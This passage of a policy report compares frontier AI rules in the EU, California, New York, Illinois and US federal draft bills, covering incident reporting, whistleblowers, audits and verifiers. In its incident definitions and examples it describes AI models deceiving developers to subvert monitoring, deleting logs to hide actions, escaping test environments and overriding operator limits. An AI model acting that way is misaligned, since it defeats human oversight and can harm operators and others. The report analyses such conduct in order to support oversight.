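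Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The think tank recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current size of the safety unit. The Digital Omnibus also gives the office more AI products to supervise. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

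The criticism of the pace seems less fair than the criticism of the resources. The Commission sent its first requests within three weeks and was preparing formal cases about four months after its powers began. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission also opened its first proceedings under that law within months, but imposed no fines in those cases during the first year.

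Hiring more officials would only partly solve the problem because, according to Christoph, the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller than the office's own staff. Evaluators appointed under Article 92 must be independent of AI providers, which excludes many of the people who know the most advanced models best. The European Commission says the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

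Without enough evaluators, the office has to rely on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

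In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) thinks that even with good access, the AI Office could miss choices developers make. Developers decide what counts as "safe", which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. An inspector could confirm every number in a company's report without learning that the company had stopped testing just before the results became worrying. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating how companies make them.

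Companies also have reason to worry about what happens to the information they hand over. A full answer to the Commission's August questions about model theft, for example, would help a thief. The Act deals with this mainly by placing duties on the officials who receive the material. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. Testing through an API reduces the risk further because the model never leaves the company. The months spent arranging secure access for ENISA suggest that meeting these standards requires practical security arrangements as well as a promise of confidentiality.

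The Commission answers doubts about its capacity by saying that it won't need its strongest powers in most cases. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. The page also says that the Commission had set up the necessary structures and expertise before August. Starting with discussions is sensible for a small office, and a company may well fix a problem sooner if nobody is threatening it with a fine. But a company that doubts whether the AI Office can carry out a full evaluation has less reason to make concessions in those discussions.

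## California, New York and Illinois: state laws on frontier developers

California's main law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have published and report certain incidents to the state. The law doesn't give officials the equivalent of the AI Office's power to demand documents or test a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which both take effect on 1 January 2027.

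### The companies SB 53 covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. The company must itself use, or plan to use, that much computation, so the law does not cover a start-up that fine-tunes another firm's model.

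A frontier developer's duties depend on its size. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large.

| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
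| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against certain whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, a company with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must report incidents, as Google must. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so the state would need another legal basis to penalise the smaller company for failing to report.

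The threshold also excludes some models made by companies that the law covers. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models at or below 10^26 operations but doesn't oblige them to. A very capable model could therefore fall outside the reporting duty if its training used relatively little computation. The European Commission can designate a model that is below the EU's threshold, but no Californian agency has a similar power.

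California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company or model is covered. The department invites public comment on the definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

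### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

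- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

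Because the harm must come from one incident, the law does not cover harm that builds up gradually. If a chatbot's medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 households over a year, the deaths would not qualify, because each incident would have far fewer than 50 victims and bad medical advice is not on the law's list.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The casualty threshold, however, became stricter. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text lowers the number of people to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

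### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

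A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

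Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith doesn't break either rule, even if it turns out to be wrong.

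### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

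The first three require that harm has already occurred. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report it to the AI Office. An agent that escaped its developer's control and wiped another company's servers would also seem to fall outside the definition, unless the damage reached a billion dollars or the agent had deceived its developer.

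Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable under SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. Suppose engineers are using a new model to write software and discover that it has been deleting logs that would have revealed what it was doing. The developer may have to report this. It would not have to if the engineers had been testing whether the model would delete its logs, because the definition excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else still counts. The developer must then judge whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no guidance on how to judge this.

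A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The report can be short. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so Cal OES may never learn the cause. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, promise updates every four weeks and a final analysis of the root cause.

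The public can also report incidents through the same online portal, which is linked on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Models still inside the company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. A developer may therefore use a new model internally for months, for example to write its own code, without owing a report. To fill this gap, large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

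A summary is due every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, but it sets no minimum number or depth of assessments, so a developer that makes few of them will have little to summarise.

Cal OES must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to know their contents. The summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets journalists and citizens request government files. The legislature's stated reason is that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

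The confidentiality of incident reports does not give developers a safe harbour. Cal OES receives the reports and only the attorney general can sue for fines, which resembles the separation between learning and punishment that Wei and Heim describe. But Cal OES may pass the reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, provided it first "strongly consider[s]" any risk to trade secrets and security. SB 53 also lacks the assurance in the EU's Code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have reason to be careful about what a report includes.

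### Whistleblowers

The state may depend on employees to learn of a danger that a company has chosen not to report. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who discloses information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

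Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. Whoever makes a disclosure gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except any officer or director accused in one. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way regardless.

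These protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed something alarming would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints that late amendments had narrowed eligibility in this way and weakened the safeguards. The word "illusion" in the title is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. That general law gives less protection to employees who report a danger that breaks no law, and there can be many such dangers because the AI law leaves most safety decisions to companies.

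### Fines

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might harm it more than the fine. Even so, the fines alone are unlikely to change when the biggest developers release a model.

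### New York: faster reports and a standing regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was rather different when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She complained at the time that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026) calls the amended law a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's approach. Its definitions and core duties now closely follow California's SB 53, though some differences remain.

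The most visible difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A developer that had to report an incident to both states would probably send them much the same report at about the same time, so New York's deadline may in practice determine when both states receive it.

New York also creates a regulator, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will have the authority to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file disclosure statements with this office and pay assessments that cover its administrative costs, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. California requires neither, so Cal OES has to wait for a company to decide that SB 53 applies to it. New York's office should at least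 have a list of the companies it supervises and an income that doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

New York's power to make rules may matter more than its shorter deadline, because its office can add detail without waiting for a new bill. In California, SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only about federal rules. The office can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, which developers can then choose to follow instead. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking, but the enacted version leaves any change to the legislature. How useful New York's power is will depend on the rules its office writes, and the state's law has not yet taken effect.

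New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, as California can, and up to $3 million for later violations.

### Illinois: independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act has the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the California and New York laws, but it strengthens the duties on internal whistleblower reporting and bars cities and counties from regulating AI. California's ban on local rules is narrower, covering only frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

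The main addition in the Illinois law is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). No other American jurisdiction requires this. An auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did, such as whether it completed every test in its framework before releasing a model. Under SB 53, an outsider usually has only the company's own summary to rely on.

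The auditor checks compliance rather than safety. If a company promises three weak tests in its framework and runs all three, it should pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reported that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California has since begun preparing for them. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

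The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The duty to have a framework also begins on the later date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). That delay matters little for companies that already have to publish a framework in California.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
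|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Main addition to the shared template | – | 72-hour reports; supervising office with rulemaking power | Annual independent audit |

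Commentators disagree about whether these laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, think the Illinois law adds to one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in February that New York had avoided one by harmonising its act with California's. Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, thinks all three laws look intentionally coordinated: California covers transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits.

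The shared definitions support Carnegie and Dunne. A company can use one count of operations, one revenue figure and largely the same framework for all three states. The states differ mainly in whom the company must deal with and how quickly. The arrangement is still fragile, since New York's office could write rules that diverge from the template, and Congress could preempt all three laws.

### California's first year

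Of the three states, only California has a law in force, and there is little public information about how well it works. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's register of such documents, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives that day as the first due date and lists no earlier edition. The attorney general must publish a similar report on whistleblowers from the same date. Until these reports appear, the public has no official count of incidents or whistleblower reports. Even then, combined figures from a handful of companies may reveal little about any single event.

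The fullest study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), by a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. It describes the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate a fast-changing technology too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, the government trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, then checks their claims. Officials can use what they learn to write better rules later.

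The study concentrates on the choices that SB 53 leaves open: which companies the rules should apply to, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions on these questions to shape its approach for years. They also conclude that the state needs more organisations capable of evaluating models, and must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They think California's policy should continue to develop after SB 53.

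Contributors to the study have since joined both the government and the companies the law regulates: one author now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The study is therefore not the view of detached outsiders, although they did the work before they moved and people with this expertise are scarce.

SB 53 provides much weaker verification than the "verify" in the approach's name suggests. It lets Cal OES receive and review reports, but gives it no power to demand the tests behind a summary, inspect a company's logs or try out a model. Officials who doubt a company's statements must turn to the attorney general, whose powers to investigate come from other laws.

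Attorney General Rob Bonta has used those powers. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while his department monitored the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

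The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, so the lawsuit is not a straightforward test of SB 53. Both laws are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing models the company knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 allows such claims because it leaves duties under other laws in place.

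The unfair-competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could use it to base a claim on a breach of SB 53. But in the most prominent Californian case against a frontier developer so far, the attorney general used general consumer and nuisance law, within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

SB 53 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. According to the State Assembly's analysis, the earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. The final version kept this approach. For example, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" outside evaluation, so a company that seldom uses outside evaluators can apparently comply by stating that in its framework.

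This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, while another promises to "take such results into account". Both then release models that fail the same test. The first has violated its framework and can be fined, but the second probably hasn't violated its own.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. If it relaxed them on 1 March and released a model under the new version on 10 March, it would seem to have until 31 March to publish the change and the reasons for it. The public could be using the model for three weeks before learning that the developer had lowered its standard.

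Defenders of the approach reply that publication turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Many large developers had published frameworks before 2025, but no law specifically required them to follow those frameworks. Now a large developer in California must comply with its framework or risk a fine. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes transparency as New York's main regulatory tool too. Rivals, journalists and researchers can compare frameworks, and a company whose framework clearly lacks substance may have to explain why.

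The text of SB 53 doesn't support the claim in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* that the law's catastrophic risk standard creates a "duty of care" that regulators and courts can evaluate. In the introductory findings, the legislature hopes that developers will take "due care", but the operative sections require them only to publish, report, tell the truth and follow their own frameworks. A developer that honestly published a reckless framework and followed it would not have broken SB 53, though it might face a lawsuit under another law.

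The argument about flexibility is stronger. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and concludes that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that fixed a list of required tests in 2025 might have missed the ability of agents to break out of their testing environments, which became a public concern in 2026. A company can add a test to its framework in a week. This supports leaving the choice of tests open, but it is a weaker reason to set no minimum at all. The state could, for instance, require companies to test for dangerous cyber capabilities and have outsiders check the results, without specifying the method.

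It is reasonable to expect these laws to generate evidence, but this is still unproven. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, and comparing them over several years should show which practices spread and which companies scale theirs back. But information about incidents and models in internal use goes to a few officials, who can't easily check it. The narrow definition of an incident further limits what officials receive. Researchers outside government may therefore get less from SB 53 than Ziosi and colleagues hope, unless the annual reports are more informative than the law requires.

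California's government has moved closer to the critics' position. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a state report prepared with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and independent testing should continue through training, development and release. The report also recommends wider incident reporting and state powers to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

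The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law, and it has begun to consider bills on the subject. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the bill in *RTFB*, a commentary on its text, as bringing SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". A more aggressive bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research by AI and make them wait before using a new model for such research. A draft federal bill could conflict with some of the new proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

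## The US federal government: from compulsory notification to voluntary sharing and draft bills

The federal government required developers to report on their largest models before any state did, but it dropped that requirement in 2025. In 2026 it relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, while members of Congress drafted bills that would restore compulsory reporting and preempt parts of the state laws.

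### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence. A company developing a model above the order's threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, the security around them, who held the model's weights and the results of its safety tests.

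The threshold was 10^26 operations, the figure the states later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that had fast enough connections between its machines and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At a third of that speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The government would therefore know which companies could train a frontier model, as well as which were already training one.

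In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. These duties would have applied whether or not an incident had occurred, and officials could have learned of a model months before it existed.

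Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The bureau never finalised the rule.

### Voluntary sharing and the October demand

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers can share models with the government before release. Officials can then assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal proposals with state laws.

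The tone became more urgent in October, after a run of incidents involving AI agents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. The same month, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (civilian network defense) published guidance on control incidents and near misses. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

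That definition covers events that the state laws mostly do not. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair software, and the agent gives itself administrator rights to get past a block. Even if the agent finishes the job and nobody is hurt, the episode could well count as a control incident because the agent overrode a limit its operator set. California probably would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

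None of these measures gives developers a general legal duty to report. The June order directs federal agencies, and developers may decline to share their models. Guidance is advisory, although an agency could write it into a contract, and a court might later treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A White House demand can put considerable political pressure on a company that wants government business. Congress has passed no law that would let officials fine a developer for failing to report a frontier AI incident.

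The government can still act forcefully through other powers. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points to restrictions on foreign users in June that led Anthropic to withdraw the affected models from all its users, for fear of breaking the rules. The restrictions came within two weeks of the government inviting developers to share models voluntarily. The think tank sees this as a sign of how much uncertainty companies and officials face without a clear statute.

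### The securities rule

Some general disclosure law already applies to AI companies. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident to the public within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

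The rule suits some AI incidents better than others. If thieves copied the weights of Google's best model, its parent company, Alphabet, would probably have to disclose the theft. If one of Google's agents broke into a small hospital's network, the rule would fit badly, because it concerns threats to a company's own information systems and the effect on its shareholders. Damage that was grave for the hospital could be trivial for a company of Alphabet's size. The rule does not apply to privately held developers with no public securities.

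### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much broader law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had helped persuade her.

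The Great American AI Act is 269 pages long and covers subjects from teacher training to data-centre cooling. Its first title deals with frontier developers and would apply to companies with over $50 million in revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties would begin at $500 million in revenue, as in the state laws, but the state laws have no equivalent of the $50 million minimum.

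Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework.

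CAISI would need far more money to do this work. The draft authorises $100 million a year for three years, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money separately.

Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, large developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by CAISI. The verifier would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only the company's compliance.

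Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks these penalties may be milder than those in the state laws, partly because New York and Illinois allow fines of $3 million for later violations. But the federal draft looks harsher on late reports, since a company that filed 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's law has no comparable daily rule.

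### Stolen weights and deleted logs

The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than those in the state laws in one respect and narrower in another. It is wider because it covers incidents that harm nobody. A developer would have to tell CAISI about stolen weights even if the thieves never used them, which California does not require.

The draft is narrower than California's law because it omits deception. A developer that caught its model deleting logs to hide its actions might have to report this to California but not to CAISI. The draft would also have preempted California's law, so possibly no government body would have received a report. This omission is serious because outsiders are unlikely to notice a model deceiving its own developer, though they can sometimes detect a break-in.

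The draft also changes the definition of catastrophic risk by dropping the states' requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident. If an agent carried out ten separate thefts of $150 million each, no single theft would reach the billion-dollar threshold in the state laws, but the total of $1.5 billion could reach it under the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them in July as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill adds deception to the list of critical safety incidents and restores the "single incident" requirement for catastrophic risk. Stolen weights and loss of control are still reportable even if they cause no harm.

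| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, to CAISI | 72 hours, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Deception of the developer | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | Licensed verifier every six months for large developers | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones |
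| Maximum fine for reporting failures | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Preemption | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Laws on three subjects, with no expiry date |

The 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That is more precise than the trigger in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer couldn't delay its report until an internal investigation had removed every doubt.

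The bill is less clear about which events must be reported. It does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent which left its test environment for ten minutes was never out of control. It sets no minimum severity for unauthorised access to weights, so an employee who opened the files without permission but copied nothing would apparently trigger a report. The bill has no separate category for near misses.

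The bill also replaces the revenue test with three tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. It becomes a large developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

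Adding a spending test is sensible, because a young company may build a powerful model long before it sells much. But requiring a developer to meet both the spending and revenue conditions removes much of the benefit. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research and earned $40 million would owe only the basic duties and would not need a framework or an audit.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would take account of advances in efficiency, but such advances are a reason to lower the thresholds, since they may let developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The bill would not give anyone the European Commission's power to designate a capable model below the threshold.

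The bill exempts verifiers' reports from the federal freedom of information law but not incident reports, although the Under Secretary must restrict access to those. To prevent an incident report's release under that law, a developer would have to rely on its general exceptions, such as the one for confidential business information. The bill also offers no safe harbour to companies that report early.

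### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would have to give a licensed verifier access to their records, staff and systems. The verifier would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws sets such a standard.

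The standard is hard to apply, however, because a verifier would have to weigh, for instance, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests, and a company would prefer to hire the more lenient one. The bill tries to limit this problem through licensing, which requires the Under Secretary to approve each verifier's methods and its independence from the industry. The Under Secretary can revoke a licence if models that the verifier approved prove inadequately protected.

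Verifiers would have to report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on that response. The company would have to send the results to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. If the verifier later decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

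The bill doesn't directly fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, although the regulations could make some corrections compulsory. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, and victims would have little chance of getting compensation from it.

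As in Europe, qualified people may be hard to find. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting only once the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to do the work, so the duty would not start if no suitable firm applied.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

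A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new evidence. A company that broke either order could face fines of $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

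The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until a final order replaced it. An unjustified order could keep a product off the market for several weeks before a judge considered it. That would seriously harm the company, but a court challenge that automatically restored access would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

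The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this limit would have prevented the sudden restrictions of June depends on the government's reasons for imposing them. Officials who relied on ordinary export or national security law, without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent, could argue that the limit didn't apply.

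### Senate bills and Amodei's outline

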